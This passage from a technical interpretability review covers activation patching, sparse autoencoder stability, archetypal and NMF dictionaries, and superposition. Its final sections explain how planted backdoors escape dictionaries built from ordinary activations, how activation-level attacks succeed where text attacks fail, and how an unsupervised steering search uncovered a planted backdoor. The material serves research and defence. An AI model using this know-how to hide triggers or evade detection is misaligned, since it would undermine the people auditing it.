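For d = (0.92, 0.38), which is halfway between the directions of Δ and w, the patch has an effect of 1.31 × 0.92 = 1.21. It adds (0.85, 0.35) to the activation, so it changes the second coordinate even though both runs have the same value there. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves that coordinate back and has an effect of −0.21. The two effects add up to the full effect of 1. For small changes in general, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part exceeds the whole only when the remaining parts move the output back.

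If the output depended only on the second coordinate, patching the whole state would not change the output. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and the new w would still have an effect of 0.5, which is a two-dimensional example of the interpretability illusion.

This example also shows that an intervention of natural size can mislead. The patch along (0.92, 0.38) has a length of 0.92, less than the natural difference of 1, and ends only 0.38 from the source activation. A patch along a single direction is never longer than the difference between the two activations used to compute it. Limiting edits to the size of natural differences would therefore not rule out this kind of inflation.

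### The training objective inflates effects

To find out where inflation comes from, *Whose Effect Is It?* trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives, on 90 tasks in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The clearest results come from the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. The usual cross-entropy objective rewards a higher probability for the source run's answer, so it favours larger effects until that probability is close to 1. With this objective, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some single direction could. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When trained instead to match the effect of replacing the input, DAS typically came within 3% of it.

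For tasks with two possible answers, the largest effect of a single direction is approximately

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole activation, where θ is the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction the output responds to. The median angle was 79.7°, which allows an effect about 3.3 times as large. At 45°, the formula gives the 1.21 of the example.

The experiments covered 18,221 combinations of a layer and a sentence part in six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,300, even when combined with a patch to one other part of the sentence. Most DAS effects there were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

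In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review after reading a verb such as "cherished" or "hated". Patching the whole activation at that verb in layer 10 had about 10% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching only the DAS direction had 86%. When the researchers held the later attention patterns fixed, the DAS effect fell to 9%. Across all the places they tested, fixing attention removed 58% of the total amount by which DAS effects exceeded those of patching the whole activation.

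These results don't contradict the low HPC scores in unmodified models. HPC doesn't clamp attention, and an unusual mixture of ordinary changes can inflate an effect without pushing any neuron out of range. An intervention can also exaggerate a mechanism that the network really uses, so inflation is a reason to doubt the size of an effect but doesn't by itself show that the mechanism is wrong.

A direction also doesn't have to be trained to have a larger effect than whole-state patching. Outside the task of completing a sentence with a name, the direction halfway between the difference in means and the average gradient, which is the direction in which the output is most sensitive, had 2.11 times the total effect of whole-state patching. The difference in means alone had 0.88 times that effect, and the average gradient alone had 0.93 times. The result for the difference in means is somewhat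 reassuring for people who use it, but the experiments swapped components between runs, and adding a steering vector at an arbitrary strength could behave differently.

Choosing among finished explanations by their success under intervention can cause a similar error. A circuit is a set of components thought to carry out a task, and researchers often test it by replacing the signals from everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that this test can rank a circuit higher even though it reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases where it had persisted. The worse circuit had ranked higher because it worked well with the replacement signals.

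### What whole-state patching can miss

*Whose Effect Is It?* recommends reporting a learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect at the same place. If the whole-state effect is not above zero, the learned effect shouldn't count as evidence that the network uses that place. But this ratio compares only effect sizes. In the three-unit network from earlier, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so it passes. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, so it would count as inflated.

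Whole-state patching at one place can also miss interactions. Suppose two components have values a and b, both normally 0, and the output is a + b + ab. Setting either value to 1 raises the output by 1, but setting both to 1 raises it by 3. Kadu and colleagues point out that patching one place at a time generally can't show whether an effect will stay the same after another component changes. They propose measuring

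Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

where Y is the output, u and v are replacement values for the two components, and 0 means that a component keeps its original value. The result is zero if the two effects simply add up. In the example it is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1.

The measurement requires runs that set both components by hand, including in combinations that ordinary inputs may never produce. Kadu and colleagues made this measurement on pairs of attention heads in GPT-2's name-completion task. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median case, although in a typical case the largest deviation was 17.4%. For these heads, the effect of patching one head was usually a good estimate of the same patch's effect after the other head changed.

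## Should dictionary directions be built from real activations?

An SAE can put its atoms anywhere in activation space, because its training objective rewards accurate reconstructions from a few atoms but doesn't require an atom to resemble an activation. This freedom seems to have a drawback, because an SAE retrained on the same data learns many different atoms. Some researchers have therefore proposed building the atoms from real activations.

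### Different seeds, different atoms

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

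Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. So one training run can miss features that a person would want to know about. The overlap between SAEs fell as they got larger and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest weights for each activation, than for SAEs that penalise the sum of the weights. Other researchers have found the opposite, possibly because their SAEs had different numbers of features that never activate. Barez and colleagues still list instability across seeds among the failure modes of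 SAEs.

An unstable feature can still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But the unstable features reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred from run to run. For example, suppose one part of the activations varies evenly in every direction of a plane. Three atoms 120° apart can rebuild any point in that plane with nonnegative weights, and so can the same three atoms rotated by 60°. The best match between the two sets has a cosine of 0.5, so none of these atoms would count as shared, even though both sets cover the same plane.

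### Why atoms can be nearly perpendicular to activations

An atom can be nearly perpendicular to the activations it helps to rebuild. It is tempting to conclude that such an atom has little to do with what the network produces, but an atom is only one part of an activation. If an activation is the sum of 64 perpendicular components of length 1, its length is 8, and the angle between it and any one component is

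arccos(1/8) ≈ 82.8°

If an activation is the sum of n orthogonal components of equal size, its cosine with each component is 1/√n, so the angle reaches 88° at about 820 components. An SAE could therefore find the right components and still have atoms at nearly right angles to the activations.

A large angle also isn't evidence that an atom is right. In a 768-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with any given activation, which is an angle of 87.9°. A true component among hundreds can therefore have about the same angle as a meaningless vector. Most atoms are inactive on most activations, so it would be more informative to compare each atom only with the activations on which it is active.

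Angles between atoms are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much two atoms dᵢ and dⱼ really interact with

(dᵢ·dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ

where zᵢ and zⱼ are their weights. Two atoms that are never active together have an interaction of zero, however small the angle between them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined an SAE in which an atom for "they" and an atom for "he" and "she" had a cosine of 0.76, but on new text the two were never active on the same token.

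A better question than the angle is whether an atom can be written as a weighted sum of activations. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that the best possible dictionary for the basic SAE objective always has this property. Up to the lengths of the atoms, it is

D = X̄(λI + Z̄ᵀZ̄)⁻¹Z̄ᵀ

The columns of X̄ are the activations minus their average, Z̄ holds the SAE's weights minus their averages, and λ is the penalty for using atoms. Everything to the right of X̄ forms a matrix of coefficients that determine how much of each activation goes into each atom. An ideal SAE therefore already builds its atoms from real activations, though trained SAEs may fall short of this optimum. The remaining choice is which coefficients to allow. If any coefficients are allowed, the atoms lie in the span of the activations. If each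 atom's coefficients must be nonnegative and sum to one, the atoms lie in the convex hull.

### Atoms as averages of activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, allow only averages. If the rows of A are the activations, the dictionary of an archetypal SAE is

D = WA

where every row of W contains nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. A row that starts (0.5, 0.5) and continues with zeros gives an atom halfway between the first two activations. All the atoms lie in the convex hull of the activations. An SAE's weights are nonnegative, so apart from any constant offset, its reconstructions lie in the cone.

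The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a 1994 method that describes data with a few extreme examples, called archetypes. Its strict form also requires every data point to be an average of the archetypes. Behdin and Mazumder (2021), in *Archetypal Analysis for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call this combination too restrictive for most practical cases. On the weekday circle, for example, the hull of the seven days has seven corners, so three archetypes inside it can't form a triangle that contains all seven days. Archetypal SAEs drop the requirement on data points.

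They also need a shortcut, because the images that Fel and colleagues used gave more than 250 million activations per pass for one model, and W would need a column for each. They first grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together, and kept only each cluster's average, its centroid. The hull of the centroids is smaller than the hull of the activations, because averaging removes the extremes. A relaxed version makes up for this:

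D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the centroids, and each row of Λ is a free adjustment with norm at most δ. Training changes W and Λ but not C.

Fel and colleagues tested these SAEs on image models. They defined stability as the average cosine between matched atoms from different training runs. On DINOv2, a model that turns images into general-purpose features, a TopK SAE had a stability of 0.542 and the relaxed archetypal SAE had 0.927. The archetypal SAE explained almost as much of the variance as the TopK SAE (89.3% compared with 89.5%). An average of 0.542 could mean that about half the atoms reappear in another run and the rest are new, or that every atom rotates by 57° between runs. Paulo and Belrose found distinct groups of matched and unmatched features in language models, which supports the first explanation for those models.

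A second test, called plausibility, compared the atoms with directions that a network is known to use. The last layer of an image classifier has one weight vector for each class, such as "rabbit". For each class, Fel and colleagues found the atom that pointed most nearly in the same direction, then averaged the alignment over all classes. With 32,000 atoms, the scores were:

| Model | TopK SAE | Archetypal, δ = 0 | Archetypal, δ = 1 |
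|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| ViT | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

This is the best evidence that archetypal atoms are relevant to the network's computation. But the loosest version did best in all three models, so staying strictly inside the hull can't be the whole explanation. With only 512 atoms, the loose version scored 0.117 on ConvNeXt, below the TopK SAE's 0.168. The classifier's weights are also reading directions, which need not match the directions that create a feature, as the discussion of probes showed. And a class's weight vector may well point towards the average activation for that class. If so, some centroids would score highly before any training.

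In a third test, each image was a collage of four objects, and the dictionary had exactly as many atoms as there were kinds of object. Archetypal SAEs classified objects as present or absent with 95% to 96% accuracy, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK SAEs. The gap is larger than it looks because always answering "absent" would be right 73% of the time if there were 15 equally common objects.

### Where does the stability come from?

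The matrix W starts as the identity matrix, so every atom begins as an exact copy of one centroid, and the centroids are the same in every run. Two archetypal SAEs with different seeds therefore start with identical atoms, while two ordinary SAEs start with unrelated random atoms. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that this shared starting point, not the hull, produces the stability. The paper distinguishes stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs that start far apart move closer together.

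To measure stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia 160M and tracked the distance between the two dictionaries over 50 million tokens. The distance was 1 minus the cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, averaged over all atoms. For ordinary TopK SAEs, it started high and fell to about 0.17. For archetypal SAEs with the usual starting point, it was zero throughout, so those runs could not show convergence. When they randomised W and Λ at the start, the archetypal distance fell from about 0.88 to only 0.35.

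This comparison may put the archetypal SAE at a slight disadvantage. A random average of thousands of centroids probably lies close to the overall average, which is a poor place for an atom to start. Running k-means separately for each seed would be a more natural way to get independent starting points.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the centroids as the starting point and removing the hull constraint instead. That turns the archetypal SAE into an ordinary TopK SAE whose atoms start at the centroids. Brzozowski and Chung ran it on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits and on the Pythia layer. Here, the distance matches each atom to a different partner:

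| SAE | DINOv2: distance / variance explained | Pythia: distance / variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 / 57.3% | 0.200 / 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 / 54.2% | 0.170 / 75.8% |
| Ordinary, centroid start | 0.068 / 57.0% | 0.112 / 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with a centroid start was the most stable in both cases, and it reconstructed activations better than the archetypal one. In these tests, the hull constraint reduced stability, but the shared starting point increased it by more. The tests cover only one class of images and one layer of one language model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not tune the settings. Still, the results undermine the claim that archetypal dictionaries are stable because of the hull constraint.

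Cosine similarity can also exaggerate stability when activations share a large common component. On the lifted weekday circle, Monday is at (1, 0, 5) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43, 5), and their cosine is 0.93. Centring the activations, which means subtracting their average, (0, 0, 5), changes the cosine to −0.90. Without centring, an atom at Monday in one run and its counterpart at Thursday in another would look like a close match. Brzozowski and Chung found a milder version of this effect in real centroids. The average cosine between pairs of centroids was 0.362 in Pythia and 0.298 in DINOv2, and almost exactly zero after centring. *Archetypal SAE* describes a preparation step that would have centred the activations, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

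Another result from Fel and colleagues fits this explanation. Their archetypal dictionary for DINOv2 had a stable rank of 5.89, compared with 141.6 for the TopK SAE. Stable rank is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the part that lies along their most common direction. That direction therefore accounted for 17% of the total in the archetypal dictionary and 0.7% in the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues interpret the low rank as a sign of better structure, but a shared offset would also lower the rank.

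Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, report a more serious failure in Pythia 160M. They studied feature absorption, in which a dictionary represents a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear with a single "fruit" atom. They measured the fraction of words in a family for which the same atom was strongest. For an archetypal SAE this fraction was 1, so the same atom was strongest for every word in the family.

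Their explanation is that averages mix related concepts. Suppose a family has K members, and each member is a shared direction of length 1 plus an individual part of length a. If k members are present in an activation and each active atom costs λ, separate atoms cost λk in total. A single shared atom costs λ plus a reconstruction error of a²k, so it is cheaper when

λ ≥ a²k/(k − 1)

Zhang and colleagues estimate that mixing multiplies this threshold by 1 − k/K for archetypal SAEs. With two of four members present and a² = 0.25, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so the SAE stops using the separate atoms at half the original value.

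The estimate assumes that no average of activations equals a single member. This is false whenever a member sometimes occurs alone, as it does in their own model of the data, because the activation is then exactly the atom the SAE needs. A large common component in the activations could also explain the collapse, since one atom close to the average activation might be the best match for every word. Their main prediction about this measure also failed for ordinary SAEs, partly because the measure depends on the size of the family. The collapse is a reason to check archetypal SAEs on language models before relying on them, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

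### Weighted sums with negative weights

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) gives atoms more freedom. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used it to break down the neuron activations inside MLPs:

A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

This time, the activations are the columns of A. The columns of Z are the atoms, and Y records how much of each atom goes into each activation. There is no encoder. The algorithm alternates between improving Y with Z fixed and improving Z with Y fixed. The second step has an exact solution,

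Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹

which is again A multiplied by a table of numbers. Some of these numbers can be negative, so the atoms lie in the span of the activations but often outside the hull.

With large weights of opposite sign, an atom can depend on tiny differences. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are almost the same, but

100 × (1, 0.01) − 100 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

An error of 0.01 in one activation could change this atom by a full unit. Shafran and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of YYᵀ, which limits such extreme weights.

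The method then makes each atom sparse by keeping its largest 1% of entries (5% in GPT-2 small, or about 154 of the 3,072 neurons) and setting the rest to zero. This step can move an atom out of the span of the activations. For example, if every activation were a multiple of (2, 1), keeping only the largest entry would turn an atom at (2, 1) into (2, 0), which is not a multiple of (2, 1). The final atoms are therefore groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and are only approximately sums of activations.

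### Does semi-NMF find better features?

Shafran and colleagues ran semi-NMF on activations from 200 sentences about 20 concepts. They tested detection by having a language model describe each atom from the texts where its weight was largest, then write five sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. An atom's score was the logarithm of its average similarity to the fitting sentences divided by its average similarity to the others. More than three quarters of the atoms scored above zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last, which correspond to ratios of about 20 and 1.6. Overall, semi-NMF did about as well as large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. It did better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences, but those are a weak baseline because they were hard to train on so little data.

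To test steering, the researchers amplified one feature while the models continued the prompt "I think that". Another language model scored how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat the difference in means. Its combined scores were still low, ranging in Llama from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23 on a scale from 0 to 2.

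Each feature's score is also the best from 14 settings (seven strengths, each with a positive or negative sign). Picking the best favours noisy methods. If the 14 scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest would be about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A method with a standard deviation of 0.2 would gain 0.34, and one with 0.1 would gain 0.17. Every method had the same choice of settings, but the chosen settings weren't retested on a second set of texts, so we can't tell how much of the advantage is luck. In later layers, the descriptions came from the output tokens that a feature promotes, which makes the test partly circular.

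Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 atoms at a time, while public SAEs have tens of thousands. They found similar scores whether they started the algorithm from random numbers, k-means or principal components. This suggests that quality doesn't depend much on the starting point, but different starting points could still produce different atoms with equally good scores.

Interventions on neurons also provide some evidence for these directions. The semi-NMF atoms for the seven weekdays in GPT-2 Large shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the "Thursday" logit by 4.5 and changed the other days' logits by between −1.7 and 0.6. This shows that the neuron groups can control the output in a specific way, which the factorization alone could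 not show.

### Convex NMF

Convex NMF combines the form of semi-NMF with the restriction of an archetypal SAE. It also approximates the activations by ZY with a nonnegative Y and no encoder, but each atom has to be an average of activations:

Z = AW

where the numbers in each column of W are nonnegative and add up to 1. Fel and colleagues compared all these methods on DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms. The last column is their measure of how far atoms are from real activations:

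| Method | Where atoms can lie | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | Anywhere | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | Span, at the optimum | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | Hull | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | Near the hull of the centroids | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

Semi-NMF was almost as stable as the two methods that keep atoms in or near the hull, although its atoms were nearly as far from the data as an SAE's. So even in the original results, a method could be highly stable without keeping its atoms near the hull. The problem with uncentred cosines may affect all of these stability scores.

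The collage test is another reason to doubt that the hull explains the archetypal SAE's success. Convex NMF also keeps its atoms in the hull, but it reached only 76% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 95% for the strict archetypal SAE, 83% for semi-NMF and 81% for the TopK SAE. Something else about the archetypal SAE, such as its encoder or its starting point, must account for much of the difference.

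### What the hull can leave out

Imagine a network with three features, each a perpendicular direction of length 1. f₁ means that a text is French, f₂ that it is about law, and f₃ that it is a question. Every text in the reference inputs has exactly two of these properties, so the only activations are

f₁ + f₂, f₁ + f₃ and f₂ + f₃

The direction for French is a weighted sum of these activations:

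f₁ = ½(f₁ + f₂) + ½(f₁ + f₃) − ½(f₂ + f₃)

This is the only combination that works, and it needs a negative weight. The true atom is therefore in the span but outside both the hull and the cone. Nonnegative weights cannot cancel the law and question features that occur with French.

The direction in the cone closest to f₁ is the average of the two French activations, f₁ + ½f₂ + ½f₃, which is 35° away. Steering with it would make a text more French, but also more legal and more like a question. A relaxed archetypal SAE would need a δ of at least 0.71 to reach f₁.

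Restricting directions to the hull causes less error when a feature appears with a wider variety of other features. If French appeared with one of 100 other features, each equally often, the average of the French activations would contain only a hundredth of each. That average would be a distance of 0.1 from f₁, at an angle of about 6°. The hull is most restrictive when a feature always appears with the same few others, which is also when someone would most want to separate them.

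If the features are linearly independent, the cone contains f₁ only if some text is French and has no other feature. Behdin and Mazumder discuss this condition, called separability. It seems unlikely to hold in a language model whose activations combine dozens of features. Dorrell finds that ordinary dictionary learning also separates features more easily when each is active alone at least once. So strict anchoring does no harm when an ordinary SAE is already likely to do well.

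Allowing negative weights makes it possible to find f₁ but doesn't guarantee it. If Y contains the true amounts of the three features, the semi-NMF update gives exactly f₁, f₂ and f₃. But three atoms that copy the three activations also give a perfect reconstruction, with one active atom per text instead of two. A basic SAE would have a lower loss with these copies, because rebuilding f₁ + f₂ from the two true features takes weights that add up to 2, while a single atom of length one in the direction of the sum needs a weight of only 1.41. Dorrell shows that this tendency to copy activations continues as dictionaries get wider, until each direction that occurs in the data gets its own atom. Such a dictionary would consist entirely of real activations but explain very little, because it would only list them.

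Centring changes the example a good deal. The average activation is ⅔(f₁ + f₂ + f₃), and subtracting it from the two French activations and averaging the results gives

⅓f₁ − ⅙f₂ − ⅙f₃

This atom is in the hull of the centred activations, and it increases French while reducing the other two features. Adding three times this atom to the English legal question, f₂ + f₃, gives f₁ + ½f₂ + ½f₃, the average of the French activations. The atom points in the same direction as the difference in means between French and English texts.

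In general, once the average is at the origin, the hull surrounds the origin, so it contains a point in every direction in which the activations vary. The constraint then limits only an atom's length, and an SAE can make up for a short atom with a larger weight. With enough centroids, an archetypal SAE on centred activations can in principle represent any direction that an ordinary SAE would need. Brzozowski and Chung centred their activations and still found worse reconstructions, probably because the constrained atoms are harder to train.

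### What anchoring can and cannot establish

An archetypal atom comes with a list of the clusters it is made of and the share of each. If someone labels an atom "deception" and most of its weight comes from detective stories, the list gives a reason to doubt the label. In semi-NMF, Y similarly shows which tokens contributed to an atom. With an ordinary SAE, a researcher can also look up the texts on which a feature is active, but those texts don't show how training produced the atom.

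Averaging weights also limit extrapolation. Unlike an atom that only has to lie in the span, an archetypal atom can't rely on a small difference between activations magnified a hundred times, and it always lies within δ of an average of real activations. The limit doesn't apply to how people use the atom. Steering can add ten times the atom, and a reconstruction can combine atoms that never occur together. Even the average may be an unusual state, like the centre of the weekday circle, where there are no activations.

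Neither property shows that the network uses the atom. Suppose the natural activations include (0, 1) and the next layer depends only on the first coordinate. An atom at (0, 1) exactly matches a real activation, but adding it has no effect on that layer. The atom may describe a regularity in the texts that doesn't affect the computation.

Fel and colleagues cite the interpretability illusion as a reason to keep atoms close to the data. Anchoring does exclude the illusory direction in the three-unit network discussed earlier, where all natural states have the form (x, 0, x) and every anchored atom therefore points along (1, 0, 1). But it also excludes (0, 0, 1), the direction of the only unit that carries the signal to the output. The remaining atom gives that unit the same weight as the first unit, which has no effect. To find out which of the two matters, a researcher has to change one without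 the other, which produces a state off the line of natural activations.

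## What can be learned from directions that natural inputs never produce?

A researcher who studies only natural activations may describe well how a network usually works but still miss what it would do on an input nobody has tried. How much this matters depends on why an activation is missing from the sample.

### Why a state can be missing

Some states are missing from the reference activations because the inputs were too narrow, and more varied text produces them. Others arise only on unusual inputs, such as garbled text or a deliberate attack, which even a large sample may not contain. A third kind cannot arise from any input.

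Mishra and colleagues prove that, in models that read only text, nearly all steered states are unreachable by any prompt. They also tried to recover prompts from activations. This worked for natural activations, but for steered ones no token matched even at the first position. The closest prompt was usually the original one, which doesn't produce the steered behaviour. Long prompts full of examples could produce similar behaviour, but their activations were further from the steered ones than the plain prompt's were. Similar behaviour can therefore arise from quite different internal states.

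Steering can produce behaviour that a user may be unable to elicit with text alone, which matters for safety testing. A simple text-based attack never succeeded against one version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand changes to its activations, but steering succeeded 91% of the time.

Which states are reachable also depends on what kind of input a model accepts. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a standard transformer can produce any output vector if its inputs can be arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. Each part of a layer computes

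x + f(LN(x))

where LN is the normalisation step and f is attention or an MLP. To get a chosen output y, we need an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). Normalisation limits the size of what enters f, and so limits what comes out, which keeps the right-hand side within a fixed distance of y. A continuous function that maps a ball into itself always leaves some point where it is, and that point is the input we need. The argument applies to each layer in turn, so suitable vectors could produce steered activations that no text can. Models that accept images often feed image vectors in alongside the text, though an image encoder may produce only a small part of the possible range. The proof also gives no efficient way to find the input.

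### Behaviours that ordinary activations don't show

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the third is zero unless the trigger is present. On ordinary text, every activation has a zero there, and so does every average, difference or other weighted sum of them. As Dorrell showed, the best possible SAE dictionary consists of such weighted sums, so it would contain nothing about the trigger. Even the loose requirement that directions lie in the span of natural activations would rule out the direction that reveals the backdoor. In a real network, the trigger's direction would probably overlap with others, and ordinary activations would vary along it a little, but nothing would mark it as important.

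Unusual inputs can still detectably change a model's activations. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without typos, then gave it stories with misspelt words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more SAE features were active in layer 6 than on clean text. Typos also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B, and misspelling 5% of the words in a set of exam questions cut its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%.

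To flag unusual inputs, Suresh and colleagues use the score

‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction, s is the typical reconstruction error, and pᵢ is how often feature i is active in the training data. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, while one that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 for each unit of its weight.

Suresh and colleagues describe the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers. But the small model's SAE was trained only on clean stories, so it might need extra atoms to approximate unfamiliar activations whether or not the model uses those concepts. In Llama, typos also tend to split words into more tokens, so features have more places to be active. This problem doesn't arise in the small model, which processes one character at a time. The score can work as an alarm under either interpretation.

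### How a combination can imitate an absent feature

Superposition gives a specific reason to expect trouble from unusual combinations. If an activation is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ and unit-length directions vᵢ, reading it along direction vⱼ gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose feature j is absent, 25 other features are active with strength 1, and each has a dot product of 0.1 or −0.1 with vⱼ. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.5. A layer that ignores values below 1 would usually be right to treat feature j as absent. But if an input activates 25 features that all have positive dot products, the total is 2.5, and the layer responds as if feature j were strongly present. Every feature in the mixture may be common on its own.

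Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that such thresholds work only while total interference stays limited. The mathematical guarantees for recovering features from superposition also assume random conditions, but an attacker can choose the worst case.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in small networks that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. They used the angles between the class directions to predict which small input changes would cause a wrong answer. The changes that an optimiser found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

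Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. In a network with only two dimensions for ten classes, the angles between class directions predicted the side effects of attacks on unrelated classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The higher correlation came from a network with too few dimensions to classify well. Its accuracy on normal images was 59%, compared with 89% for the network with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

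### Does interference carry over between models?

If two networks arrange their features in the same way, an attack that exploits interference in one should also work on the other. In small networks studied by Stevinson and colleagues, the training data determined how similar the arrangements were. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When features occurred together in a single cyclic pattern, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

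In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for shared interference in language models. In Pythia 70M and GPT-2 small, they found pairs of SAE features with unrelated descriptions but similar directions. Steering with one feature made words associated with the other more likely. Within a single model, geometry partly explains this, because pushing an activation along one feature's direction also moves it along any feature direction at a small angle to the first. More surprisingly, some of these links also affected larger Llama and Gemma models, even when the researchers used only text.

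In all three larger models, text associated with interfering features brought place names into the top 30 predictions only about two to four percentage points more often than random text did. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 28.2% for this text, 24.5% for random text and 37.2% for text about places. Several other types of feature showed no clear transfer.

Some of these links may also be real associations rather than accidental overlap. Gong and colleagues suggest that a link between Beethoven and frustration might reflect writing about his deafness. Language models asked to explain 459,229 of the shared pairs found a plausible connection for 27.7%. In a separate test, a model was shown two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions and asked which was more closely related. It chose the pair with more interference 64.3% of the time. Interference that follows the structure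 of language would naturally recur in different models, but the features would then be less clearly unrelated.

### Searching for behaviours without naming them

An attacker who changes a model's activations directly can dictate long stretches of its output. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, found that the length of text an attacker can dictate grows in proportion to the number of token positions whose activations are changed, reaching about 1,000 tokens in some cases. Across models of very different sizes, controlling one bit of output took about 16 to 25 bits of input. At 20 bits of input per bit of output, a 512-dimensional activation stored with 16 bits per number (8,192 bits in total) is enough to dictate about 26 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

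One of Fort's altered activations made a model output a 40-token poem. This doesn't show that the model had learned the poem, because the optimiser may have encoded the text in the activation. Whenever changing activations elicits a behaviour, the change itself may have supplied some or all of it.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a way to look for behaviours without specifying them in advance. In its simplest form, the method searches for a vector v that maximises

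‖h_later(v) − h_later(0)‖ with ‖v‖ = R

where h_later(v) is a later layer's activation after adding v to an earlier one. The objective refers to no behaviour and doesn't require natural states. Different random starts lead to different vectors, and a person then reads what the model writes with each. At moderate values of R, some vectors produced fluent and very different answers, while random vectors of the same length mostly produced paraphrases.

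A vector found using a single arithmetic problem made a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model work through the steps of other problems of the same kind, raising its accuracy on them from 11% to 63%. The vector was the same for every problem, so it couldn't have contained the answers, which makes this result much better evidence of a capacity in the model than the recited poem. The method also uncovered a planted backdoor using one prompt that didn't contain the trigger, though it failed to find subtler backdoors.

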